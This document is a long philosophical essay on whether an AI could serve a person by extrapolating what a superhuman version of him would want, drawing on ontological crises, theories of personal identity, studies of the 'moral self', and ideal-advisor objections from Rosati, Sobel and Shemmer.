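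The corridor is an easy case because the right end looks and behaves the same in both models. But if the agent had wanted to stand one step from the left end, the same map would assign full value to standing there in the new corridor and about half that value to standing in the middle. It is hard to see why the agent should want that. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. He also notes that people face ontological crises, and suggests finding out how they resolve them.

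People who learn that their values rest on a false belief may respond in different ways. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay about directing an AI towards the things people care about, imagines someone who tries above all to make the ghosts of their ancestors happy. This is their reason for being honest and hard-working, and for not murdering their relatives. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might drop the explanation and keep the values. They might drop every value they had justified by ghosts, leaving them with things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but not much concern for truth or family. Or they might try to work out which values they would have had anyway, and keep only those.

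If H is this person, each reaction leads to a different H+, though every H+ has the same correct beliefs about ghosts. This is a problem for Railton's hope that a full description of A+'s beliefs would largely determine his desires. The problem also arises in what looked like the easiest of the four cases, where H gets more facts and nothing else changes.

The essay points out that there is no difficulty if H's present beliefs and values already determine how he would respond to the news, because the AI could learn his response along with everything else about him. The difficulty comes when H doesn't trust his own response. He might predict that the news would leave him cynical for years, and not regard his cynical self as a guide to what he really values.

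One reader of *The Pointers Problem* objects that most of a person's wants don't depend on a belief in ghosts, so someone who lost that belief would go on protecting their family much as before. This is probably true of most people who have stopped believing in ghosts. But H+ might revise ideas that nearly everything H wants depends on, such as what a person is or what it means to make a free choice. We don't know whether superhuman knowledge would change those ideas, but H can't rule it out just because his values have survived smaller corrections to his beliefs.

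A better reply is that H doesn't need to have the best understanding of what he cares about. In the essay's example, H wants to be rid of his depression and thinks of it as a single condition, when it is several interacting problems. He might meet a psychiatrist with outstanding qualifications and a record of effective treatments, and come to trust her judgement of how depressed he is more than his own. The essay suggests that an AI should likewise use whichever models people believe best track the things they care about. The AI could then use better concepts than H's without simply replacing his concerns. This works well as long as H can judge whom to trust. He can see that the psychiatrist's patients recover, but it is less clear what he could check if an AI told him that "person" was a confused idea and that it had found a better one to care about.

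### The ants' council

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2025) explores a much larger gap in understanding. He asks how humans would behave if they somehow did what ants wanted, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and answers with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the early memoirs, humans stick to tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and whole colonies die of a fungus that the humans are not free to treat. In another, humans have more freedom but a badly chosen goal, so they farm anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them beside the nests.

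The sixth memoir describes humans who treat the ants' concepts as sacred. They have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants on Earth from disease, meteorites and eventually the changing sun. But they may not alter an ant hill or move one into space, because that would violate the concept of the Ant Hill. Conitzer thinks some people might accept this kind of alignment. He also wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but humans who keep the ants' concepts exactly as they are can never find out.

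The humans in the seventh memoir do try to find out what ants would want. Its narrator is a junior engineer who helps to accelerate ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably want this. It gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour and the little they communicate. Its members have many rival theories about how to interpret this evidence, and the decision about space travel was controversial. They are now considering what ants would want in experiments modelled on Schrödinger's cat.

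The Council is asking this section's opening question about ants, namely what they would want if they could understand what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because to comprehend these options "the ants would have to be different from what they are." He suggests that the Council might fall back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But that would reflect the Council's views about what is good for ants more than the ants' own concepts or desires.

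His doubt is stronger for some of the memoirs than for others. No ant could understand an antifungal drug, but the drug would keep the colony alive, which ants already do a great deal to achieve. Similarly, H often doesn't know how a doctor's drug works, and he doesn't need to, because he knows whether he wants to get better. Watching other colonies from a fast spaceship is different, because nothing ants do now seems to count for or against it. So the Council may have definite answers about incomprehensible means to familiar ends, but none about new ends.

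Unlike an ant, H knows that there are things he can't understand, and he can have wishes about how others should decide for him when they come up. He might say that he would rather stay recognisably human than enjoy pleasures he can't imagine. This could give a council for H guidance that the ants' Council lacks. It wouldn't settle every case, because H would have to state his wish in his present concepts, and "recognisably human" is open to interpretation too.

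Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI might understand every subject only about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as people could after a few generations of work. It would then not be as far above us as we are above ants. With enough time and help, H could weigh in on decisions, so there would be much less need to guess what he would want.

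One argument for this is that human intelligence is already close to a local peak that AI designers won't get far beyond. Conitzer finds that implausible, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let human understanding keep growing. But that closes the gap only if nothing important is permanently beyond us, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence against it, he mentions that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it.

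The example is less discouraging than it sounds. Physicists use quantum theory very successfully without that grasp, and the rest of us have firm opinions about the devices they have built with it. H can have a preference about a technology without a feel for its physics. But this is another case of unfamiliar means to familiar ends, so it doesn't show that H could keep up if the ends changed too.

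The memoirs also depend on what Conitzer calls the "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption. Humans, like the ants in the story, keep roughly the bodies and brains they have now, and AI helps them only by communicating with them. Without this assumption, the Council could stop interpreting and instead give an ant the faculties to understand space travel, then ask what it wanted. The enhanced ant might not be the same ant, and the Council would have to design the enhancement before it could ask. Ants follow scent trails, and a trail can lead them round in a circle until they die. The Council would have to decide whether following the trail is something ants care about or a poor way of finding food, and the enhanced ant's answer might depend on that decision.

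## Would the superhuman still be the same person?

If the Council enhanced an ant and asked what it wanted, the ant that answered might not be the same ant. An AI that extrapolates H similarly risks working out in detail what H+ would want when H+ is a different person from H.

People use "the same person" in two senses. If a woman called Baffles loses much of her memory and her character changes dramatically, her friends may say that she isn't the same person any more. They mean that she has become a different sort of person, and they assume that she still exists. Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, separates this from the question of whether Baffles still exists, which concerns numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. H might survive an upgrade but become somebody his friends would avoid. A perfect duplicate of H would be exactly his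 sort of person, but if H is alive in the next room, the duplicate is someone else. Anyone who insists that H+ must still be H could mean either sense.

### Four accounts of survival

Most philosophers who have written about survival since the early twentieth century think it consists in some psychological relation. The simplest candidate is memory, so a future person is H if they can remember what H is experiencing now. Olson illustrates an old objection with a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but as an elderly woman she remembers her legal career and nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the lawyer is the student and the elderly woman is the lawyer, but the elderly woman is not the student. That is impossible, because if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

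Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) addresses this with two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention the person later acts on, or a trait that lasts. It comes in degrees, and Parfit counts it as strong when the number of direct links is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The elderly woman may have hardly any direct links to the student, but she is continuous with her because each day between them is strongly connected to the next. On the version Parfit favours, a future person is H if he is psychologically continuous with H and nobody else is.

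On this account, many superhumans would still be the same person. H loses a few false beliefs when he learns more facts, but he keeps almost everything else. If he spent thousands of years thinking, his mind each day would be strongly connected to his mind the day before. He could also survive gaining new faculties if he gained them slowly enough. It is harder to say whether an AI built from a model of H would be him, because that depends on whether copying is the right way to inherit someone's mind. Olson reports that Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move to a new brain if a machine transferred all his mental states, and that Peter Unger thinks he could not. An AI trained on H's letters and choices has a weaker claim to be H than one made from a brain scan, since his letters leave out much of what he remembers.

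Animalists, such as Olson, say that we are organisms and that most of what happens in our minds has no bearing on whether we survive. The usual objection is that animalism implies H would stay behind with an empty skull if surgeons moved his brain into another head, which few people believe. Animalists generally admit that this objection has force, but they reply that a healthy human organism appears to think. If H were something other than the organism in his chair, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and H would have no way of knowing which of them he was. For animalists, H survives any increase in knowledge or ability as long as the organism lives, whatever he ends up wanting. They hold that the AI built from a model is not H, however good the model, because it is not that organism, but they can still accept that it is a person.

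Other philosophers, such as Joseph Butler and Richard Swinburne, take identity to be a further fact beyond the psychological and physical ones. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, illustrates the appeal of this view with a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half of your brain with silicon circuits. The person who wakes up has the other half of your brain and many of your traits. It is natural to think that this person must either be you or not be you, with no partial answer. Butler and Swinburne accept that this requires an indivisible soul. On their view, each version of H+ either is or isn't the original person, but a brain scan won't reveal which, since engineers could copy every memory without transferring the soul.

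Asking H+ would not help either. Olson imagines a machine that scans a person in one box and assembles a duplicate in another. The person and the duplicate wake up with the same apparent memories, and each concludes for the same reasons that he is the original.

*Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2011) describes narrative accounts, on which the unity of a person's life is a narrative unity. On this view, H+ has a good claim to be H if H+ can look back on H's decision to be enhanced, and on what followed, as episodes in one life. The claim is much weaker if H's old projects strike H+ as meaningless. This approach seems better suited to describing what sort of person H is than to determining whether he still exists, since two duplicates could tell the same story about their past.

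The table applies these accounts to the four ways of being superhuman. An AI can ask what H+ would want without creating H+, so each entry describes what would be true if someone made the change.

| Version of H+ | Psychological continuity | Animalism | Soul or further fact | Narrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H with more facts | Still H | Still H | Almost certainly H | Still H, unless the facts undermine his story |
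| H after a very long time thinking | Still H, perhaps with few direct links left | Still H while the organism lives | Probably H, but nobody could check | H if he can still see it as one life |
| H with new mental faculties | H if the changes are gradual | Still H while the organism lives | Either H or not, but nobody could check | H if the enhancement makes sense within his story |
| An AI built from a model of H | H only if copying is the right kind of cause and there is one copy | Not H | Either H or not, but nobody could check | Possibly H, but a second copy could say the same |

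The accounts mostly agree that H with more facts would still be H, which was in little doubt. They disagree most about the AI built from a model, which may be the easiest kind of H+ to build.

### Fourteen small upgrades

A gradual enhancement can preserve continuity and still leave very little of H. Suppose that each upgrade keeps 95% of the direct connections to the version before. If each one removes a random 5% of whatever remains of the original H, the share left after n upgrades is

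0.95ⁿ

Suppose each upgrade preserves 95% of H's remaining psychological connections, counting the connections H ordinarily has from one day to the next as 100%. After thirteen upgrades 51% remain, and after fourteen 49%, which is just below Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness to H. After fifty upgrades 8% remain, and after a hundred less than 1%. But every version is strongly connected to the one before it, so H is psychologically continuous with the hundredth.

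How many of H's original connections survive depends on which ones each upgrade replaces. If engineers replace the same 5% each time, H keeps the other 95% indefinitely. If each upgrade replaces a different 5% of the originals, none are left after twenty upgrades.

A man of eighty may also have few direct links to the boy he was at eight, so the arithmetic doesn't show that enhancement would kill H. But Railton hoped to reach his idealised A+ through small changes, and these can add up to someone who has almost nothing of H left. A designer who compares each version with the one before will approve all hundred, while one who compares each version with H, and insists on strong connectedness, will stop at the fourteenth.

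Upgrades also add to H's mind. If each one doubles its contents, the fourteenth version has a mind 16,384 times as large, and what survives of H makes up about one part in 34,000 of it. These additions don't lower Parfit's count, which measures only how much H+ has kept. They might matter under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a later being is connected to you if she is in her mental states "in large part because of" yours. Whether H+ meets that definition then depends largely on where the new contents came from. Something H+ learned because H was curious about it owes more to H than a module that engineers would have installed in anybody.

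### One human, two superhumans

A person can survive with half a brain, and surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy. Suppose surgeons put each of H's hemispheres into a different empty head, and call the two people who wake up Lefty and Righty. Each is psychologically continuous with H. If continuity were enough for identity, H would be both Lefty and Righty, so Lefty would be Righty. But Lefty and Righty are two different people, so continuity isn't enough for identity.

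The same thing happens more easily with computers. The two AIs built from one scan of H, the lover of monasteries and the lover of cities, can't both be H.

Parfit's clause that nobody else is continuous with H is meant to deal with this by implying that neither copy is H. But a single copy would have been H, other things being equal, so whether the monastery-lover is H depends on whether someone switched on a second machine, perhaps in another country. David Lewis proposed instead that two people shared a single body until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, "what H wants" was already ambiguous before the scan, because "H" named two people.

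An AI that only imagines different upgrades avoids the contradiction. Suppose it considers one future in which H comes to love monasteries and a separate future in which he comes to love cities. Each future contains only one H+, so each H+ could pass the test of being H. But then the AI can't use identity to decide which of them to follow.

Parfit draws the more radical conclusion from such cases that identity is not what matters. He argues that if having one copy on a computer is as good as ordinary survival, a second copy can't make it as bad as death, and asks, "how can a double success be a failure?" In his view, we have reason to care that someone in the future will be psychologically connected or continuous with us, whether or not that person is us.

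Parfit's second argument is from intermediate cases. He thinks a person's survival is like a nation's. Someone can know everything about the Norman Conquest and still have to decide, partly arbitrarily, whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. The same goes for whether the person who wakes up after the hemisphere upgrade is you. Parfit thinks nothing of practical importance could depend on such a decision.

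In *What counts as death?*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term effects of AI, regards himself as constantly being replaced by new people who share his personality, relationships and projects, and he finds this easy to live with. He cares about these people much as he cares about friends. If someone split his brain and combined each half with half of another person's, he would care about the two resulting people more than he cares about a stranger, but less than he cares about himself an hour from now.

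Some philosophers think that Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who values cubes but is indifferent to six-sided solids with square faces. When he learns that the two are the same, he should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Similarly, if identity turns out to be continuity without branching, we should value continuity without branching. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably lose interest in it. The amethyst seems the closer comparison, because Parfit argues that identity is much shallower than people assume.

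In a more limited reply, Mark Johnston accepts that we can reasonably extend our self-concern to people who aren't us in bizarre cases like fission, but denies that this shows anything about normal life. Even if he is right, his view gives little support to a strict identity requirement for H+, since turning H into a superhuman AI is also a bizarre case.

If Parfit is right, we should ask how strongly H+ is connected to H, and in which respects, rather than require that H+ still be H. Both copies might be strongly connected to H even though they can't both be H, and the hundredth upgrade might be only weakly connected even though the chain is unbroken. Someone who believes in souls will reject this replacement, but a designer can't test for souls.

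### Surviving as a posthuman

Transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence, have had to consider whether H could actually become H+. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that brains, unlike microprocessors, begin to decay permanently after several decades, and that machines have far greater potential for intelligence. He also argues that the matter is urgent, because about 150,000 people die every day without access to the technology. Susan Schneider describes the expected route from moderate enhancements, such as brain implants, through uploaded or silicon minds to superintelligence. She and other philosophers have pointed out that whether you would still exist at the end depends on disputed questions about identity.

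Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement on grounds closer to H's values. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that experiences and ways of life that humans rightly value might have no value for radically enhanced beings. This could be true of H+ even if H survived the change.

Weir argues that the usual case for becoming posthuman is incoherent because it relies on two incompatible views of personal identity. People want to be uploaded so that they can go on living, but on Parfit's argument, caring that much about one's own survival makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact. Transhumanists argue that the upload would be the same person because a person is a pattern of memories and dispositions, which a computer could preserve. That argument assumes that identity is not a deep further fact.

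Someone could accept Parfit's view and still place some value on continuity. Weir replies that this value will be modest and will shrink as the connections weaken. He would prefer to live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. People who value the connections have reason to choose enhancements that keep as many as possible, and such enhancements will tend to be conservative about human nature.

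The dilemma threatens extrapolation less than it threatens uploading. In extrapolation, H+ is an adviser to H, and an adviser doesn't have to be the same person as the one asking for advice. H isn't hoping to enjoy life as H+, so he doesn't need a reason to want to become H+. But Weir's last point still applies. If H+ has to keep strong connections to H, the designer has a reason to stop the enhancement early, and H+ may then understand less than the AI that is supposed to serve H.

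### What do people think makes someone the same person?

Parfit's view leaves us to decide which connections matter most. Psychologists have asked members of the public, and memory did surprisingly badly.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after an accident. Participants read different versions of how the transplant affected him, then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he lost his desires or his memories of his life. It passed the neutral point only when he lost his moral conscience, reaching 4.8.

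In another of their studies, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much the person taking each pill would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, while losing memories of commuting scored 22%.

Two studies suggest that people would tolerate large gains in ability more readily than changes of character. In one, 118 participants chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation if a person's "true self" survived. They picked honesty in 89% of the trials that included it and being smart in 38%, a lower rate than for any of the ten moral traits. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change altered his true self. Becoming cruel scored 71%,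 while becoming better at planning ahead scored 39% and becoming better at multitasking 32%. But becoming better at multitasking is a much smaller change than becoming superintelligent, and nobody was asked about a friend who could follow every transaction in an economy.

These were reactions to stories, but Strohminger and Nichols found a similar pattern in real patients (*Neurodegeneration and Identity*, 2015). They surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the patient was still the same person underneath. The average rating was 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for ALS. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much the illness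 impaired daily life.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the separate effect of each symptom. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure for language loss was 0.15. Memory loss had no measurable effect, which is striking because philosophers since Locke have placed memory at the centre of identity. However, the same relative reported both the symptoms and the loss of identity, so a wife who felt she was living with a stranger may also have judged her husband's morals more harshly.

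The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, draws on the case of a railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain. In the study, 140 people each read about either a kind Phineas who became cruel or a cruel Phineas who became kind, then rated whether he was the same person from 1 (the same) to 7 (a different person). The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better.

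Tobia found the same result with a story by Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to later in life, because he regards his ideals as essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. Another 140 people read either this story or a reversed one, in which a young anti-socialist grows into a man who wants to give the land away. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversal.

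Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports a further experiment, in which a man wakes from brain surgery with a changed character and asks researchers to destroy data about his earlier self. Participants rated whether he was the same person and so entitled to have the data destroyed. The average rating was 3.80 when he had become cruel and 2.77 when he had become kind.

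All six of Tobia's averages are below the midpoint of 4, so even his participants who read about a decline leaned towards saying it was the same person. However, *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project, reports that Prinz and Nichols found that positive and negative moral changes both disrupt identity more than memory loss does.

These participants may not have been thinking about numerical identity. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that they were judging similarity. If Jim loses his conscience, his passport is still valid and he still owes his debts. Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two senses of "the same". When researchers in Lithuania made the difference explicit, participants were more willing to say that someone survived the loss of his memories. English speakers switch between the senses without noticing. As Urminsky and Bartels observe, someone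 whose grandmother has dementia may say both that they lost her long ago and that they visited her today.

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to meet the objection by asking participants about someone they loved. In their scenario, a mad scientist swaps that person's brain with a stranger's, and participants say which patient, if either, is their loved one. The share who answered "neither" was 18% when the operation caused no psychological change and 40% when it destroyed both patients' consciences. Everett and colleagues conclude that people are tracking something like personal identity. That may be true of some participants, but most still picked one of the patients.

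The dispute matters less for H than for the metaphysics. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful repeat of the main finding in 2025. Even if the finding concerns only whether someone remains the same sort of person, we may want H+ to preserve that. If Parfit is right, this similarity could matter more than numerical identity.

### If values make the person

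Suppose H's values are a large part of what makes him H. An H+ with very different values would not be H, and an AI told to follow only an H+ who is still H would have to ignore him. The AI would therefore have to decide which wants are acceptable in H+ before it could consult H+ to find out what H would want if he were superhuman.

This is circular, and it can wrongly exclude candidates. The believer in ancestral ghosts loses his deepest value when he learns that there are none, though all he has done is learn a fact. A strict test of values would count him as a different person, even though the table treats his case as the safest.

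The designer could avoid this problem by using a test of identity that doesn't depend on values. Animalists hold that H is still H as long as his organism lives, and H might keep the same soul however his values change. A memory test would also work, since H+ could remember everything H remembers. But H+ could then pass the test and want the opposite of everything H cares about. People who ask that H+ still be H usually want to rule this out, and only a test that depends on values can do that.

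The young nobleman's case shows a drawback of such a test. Suppose he asks what a superhuman version of himself would do with the land. H+ might still want to help the peasants but see that small plots would leave them hungry, and so prefer to run the estate for their benefit. He could accept this as a better-informed version of his own view. Or H+ might have concluded that socialism was a mistake and that he should keep the land. The young man has already said that he would regard someone like that as his corrupted later self. The test would protect his ideals if they are sound, but it would also rule out any later self who could bring him a good argument against them.

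A looser test would hold only broad traits fixed. In the studies, the traits people treat as central are mostly broad ones, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and an honest and compassionate H+ could want monasteries or great cities. So the circle need not determine most of what an AI would have to decide. But broad traits protect less of what H cares about. A compassionate H+ might extend its concern to every insect on Earth and want resources for them that H would have wanted for his daughter. Whether that is a better-informed version of H's compassion or someone else's compassion depends on how closely we tie H's compassion to the people he loves.

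The evidence suggests that whoever judges whether the superhuman is still the same person will consult their own values. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) conclude that people take moral goodness to be the fundamental quality that defines a person. In a large replication assessed by PCI Registered Reports, a peer-review platform, both liberal and conservative participants saw a change as closer to someone's true self when it agreed with their own moral and political views. Participants also saw morally good changes as closer to the true self, though the effect was smaller than in the original study (an effect size of 0.20 against 0.39, according to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*). Two designers with different politics could therefore examine the same superhuman and disagree about whether it was still the original person.

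Tobia cites work in which people showed the same tendency when they judged changes in themselves, so letting H decide would not remove it, though it seems fairer. H would more readily recognise himself in an H+ who had moved in a direction he already thought good, and might disown one who had discovered that H had been wrong.

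## Could a superhuman self say what is good for the human self?

H can take advice from someone who isn't him, as he does when he sees a doctor. But the advice has to fit H's situation, and H+ is in a very different one. Even a slightly improved version of a person can be a bad model for that person to copy.

The philosopher Gary Watson imagined a man who has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, asks what this man has reason to do. A fully rational version of him would not be angry, so he would walk across the court and shake hands. If the real player tried that, he would probably hit his opponent once he was within reach. The rational version would therefore want the real player to leave the court at once.

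According to the review of *Ethics and the A Priori* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Smith uses the case of the squash player to choose between two models. On the example model, a person has reason to do what their fully rational self would want to do. On the advice model, they have reason to do what their fully rational self would advise them to do. The squash player has reason to shake hands on the example model and to go home on the advice model, which Smith prefers.

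Anyone who accepts the example model commits what the philosopher Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in 1978. People commit it when they define something by what would happen under a certain condition and don't notice that the condition would change the thing they are defining. Suppose we say that H has reason to look something up if and only if a fully informed H would want to look it up. H doesn't know when the last train leaves, so he has good reason to check the timetable. A fully informed H would already know and wouldn't want to check, so our definition wrongly implies that H has no reason to.

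Railton avoids the fallacy by asking what A+ would want A to want. The enhancement gives A+ more knowledge but leaves A as ignorant as before. A+ knows when the train leaves and knows that A doesn't, so he would want A to check the departure time.

A drawback of the advice model is that people can't always act on the reasons behind the advice. The philosopher Robert Johnson imagines a man who believes he is James Bond. A sane version of him would advise him to see a psychiatrist, but he can't act on the reason for that advice while he still thinks he is Bond. Many philosophers hold that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. Tubert argues in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that the advice model can meet this requirement. This drawback matters less when an AI acts for H, because the AI can sometimes do what H+ advises without H having to act.

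### "What would H do if he were superhuman?"

This is probably the most natural way to put the question to an AI, and it uses the example model. H+ might buy more computer hardware and store copies of its mind in several countries, but H has no use for either. Or suppose H's daughter has a rare illness. H+ might design a new drug overnight and give it to her, but H could kill her if he tried the same.

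The question has some use in alignment, because the AI will be the one acting and it has superhuman abilities, so it could make the drug. The AI can therefore often copy the methods H+ would use, but it shouldn't copy aims that H+ has only because of its own situation, such as wanting more hardware. A better question is what H+ would want a being with H+'s abilities to do for H, given what H is actually like.

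H+ still needs some standard for deciding what to want for H. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advice model doesn't supply one. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We learn something about the man's goals from this, but nothing about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if H+ wanted a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for H, we would conclude that H+ had a perverse wish to see H suffer, not that hard work was good for H.

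The obvious remedy, requiring H+ to be benevolent towards H, is circular because benevolence means wanting what is good for H, which the theory was supposed to define. Another remedy is for H+ to start with what it wants for itself and leave out whatever H wouldn't enjoy. In Shemmer's example, an informed self who has learned to appreciate fine wine knows that the actual self, with his untrained palate, wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Shemmer thinks this remedy is also circular, because it relies on the idea of pleasure to explain what is good for someone.

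The circularity is a serious problem for a definition but less of one for a designer, who could tell H+ to care about H the way H now cares about himself. H already has that attitude, so the designer can point to it without a theory of the good. But H doesn't always care about himself sensibly, and a designer who corrects this again needs a standard.

Shemmer instead requires that the adviser's wishes be reasonable and justifiable in principle to H, or at least to someone H has good reason to trust. He considers an informed self who converts to a religion when the evidence permits this but doesn't demand it. The convert may want H to convert too, but H has no good reason to, even after hearing that his informed self would like him to. Shemmer concludes that what an informed self can reasonably want H to want depends on what it could reliably convey to him. He thinks this is too narrow to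 be what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

Applied to H+, this limit would rule out much of what Yudkowsky calls long-distance volition, which the person finds incomprehensible. How much it rules out depends partly on Railton's phrase "want A to want". H+ could want H to have a drug without wanting H to desire that particular molecule. But when H+ recommends a new way of life, H would have to live it, so it matters much more whether anyone could explain to him why he should.

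### Can one adviser appreciate every life?

Some information is easy for an adviser to have. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire disappears, and nobody needs special experience to see why. But if H is choosing between a monastery and a city, he also needs to know what it would be like to live in each.

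Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind this as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could take in all the points of view they would have in their different possible lives. She argues that nobody could occupy it. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness.

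1. To say which of H's possible lives would be best for him, H+ must fully appreciate what each would be like for the person living it.
2. Fully appreciating some lives requires having certain traits. It takes a sympathetic person to appreciate the sympathetic life and an obtuse person to appreciate the obtuse one.
3. Some of these traits are incompatible, so no single person can have them all at once.
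4. H+ could only appreciate all the lives by changing its traits to suit each one, like a chameleon.
5. An adviser that changed so completely would have no personality of its own from which to prefer one life to another.
6. So no adviser can both appreciate all of H's possible lives and choose between them.

Choosing the obtuse life means letting your sympathy wither, so the person who comes out of it judges by different standards. This problem doesn't arise every time people compare experiences they can't have at the same time. Nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once, but most people know which they prefer, and eating either one leaves their tastes much as they were.

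The second premise is more doubtful. A good novelist can write a convincing bully without being one, and a superhuman mind might predict everything an obtuse man would feel and do without becoming obtuse. Rosati could answer that the novelist still sees the bully's life from outside. Whether this matters depends on how much of a life's value can be seen only from inside, and a superhuman could probably find that out only by trying some of the lives.

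The step from chameleon to no personality is also questionable. H has ideals about what sort of person to be, and H+ could keep these while it tries on different traits. H might be rather obtuse now but admire kind people, so his admiration could favour the sympathetic life. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, makes a related reply to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of their motivation. However, H formed his ideals before he appreciated either life. If H+ holds them fixed, it can't use what it learns to correct them.

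Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies to an adviser who knows everything about H's options, but doesn't rule out one who knows everything H is capable of knowing. This second point does little to defend H+ as an adviser, because H+ was supposed to know more than H could.

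### Living one life after another

If H+ can't take in all of H's possible lives at once, perhaps it could live them one after another. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers this and concludes that the whole approach is unworkable.

Suppose H+ lives each of H's possible lives in turn and remembers the earlier ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls the example of a first kiss. H has many possible first kisses, with different people in different lives, but H+ can experience only one of them as a person who has never kissed anyone. H+ would remember that kiss during all the later ones, so they would not be the same experience for H+ as for H. The same problem would arise with grief, religious conversion and the birth of a first child. The more lives H+ lived, the less H+ would know about what the next one would be like for H.

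The order of the lives would matter too. A monastery might feel like a relief to someone who had just spent a lifetime in a noisy city, but dull to someone who had spent that lifetime on an expedition. Ten lives can be lived in over 3.6 million different orders.

In what Sobel calls the amnesia model, H+ forgets each life before it begins the next, so it experiences each first kiss as its first. When H+ has lived all the lives, it gets its memories back and compares the lives.

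Sobel objects that remembering a life can be very different from living it. A monk may have spent sixty years without doubting that God heard his prayers. H+ remembers that the monk was certain, but it also remembers lives as a contented atheist, and perhaps a life in which it studied why people believe in God. With those other memories, it may be unable to recover what the monk's certainty was like. So when H+ compares the lives, it may no longer be able to appreciate what living them was like.

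Sobel also suggests that the process might drive H+ mad, since H+ would suddenly remember living thousands of lives as different people. A designer could require H+ to stay sane, but perhaps anyone who could withstand the process would be too unlike H to speak for him.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson defended CEV, as applied to one person, against Sobel in 2013. They point out that an ideal-advisor theory defines what is good for someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI that extrapolates H only needs to estimate what is good for him, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

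This helps with small errors. If H+ remembers the monk's certainty a little less vividly than the monk felt it, its advice may still be much better than H's own guess. But an estimate can be slightly wrong only if there is a fact that doesn't depend on it, as the temperature doesn't depend on a thermometer's reading. If what H+ would want defines what is good for H, there is no such fact. If something else defines what is good for H, Muehlhauser and Williamson need to explain what that is before they can know that the errors are small.

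An AI could also avoid the madness by predicting and recording H's response to each life separately, so that no one mind holds all the memories. This works fairly well if H's good is just how satisfying his life feels to him, because the AI could then add up how each moment would feel and compare the totals. But the most satisfying life open to H might be that of a successful murderer, and H+ presumably wouldn't want that for him. If H's good also depends on what he values, someone still has to compare the lives by some set of values, which was the difficulty with the amnesia model.

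### A parliament of selves

H also has different values at different ages, and an AI could extrapolate him at twenty, fifty or eighty. Sobel argues that these versions may disagree and it would be arbitrary to listen to only one. This is often called the problem of too many voices.

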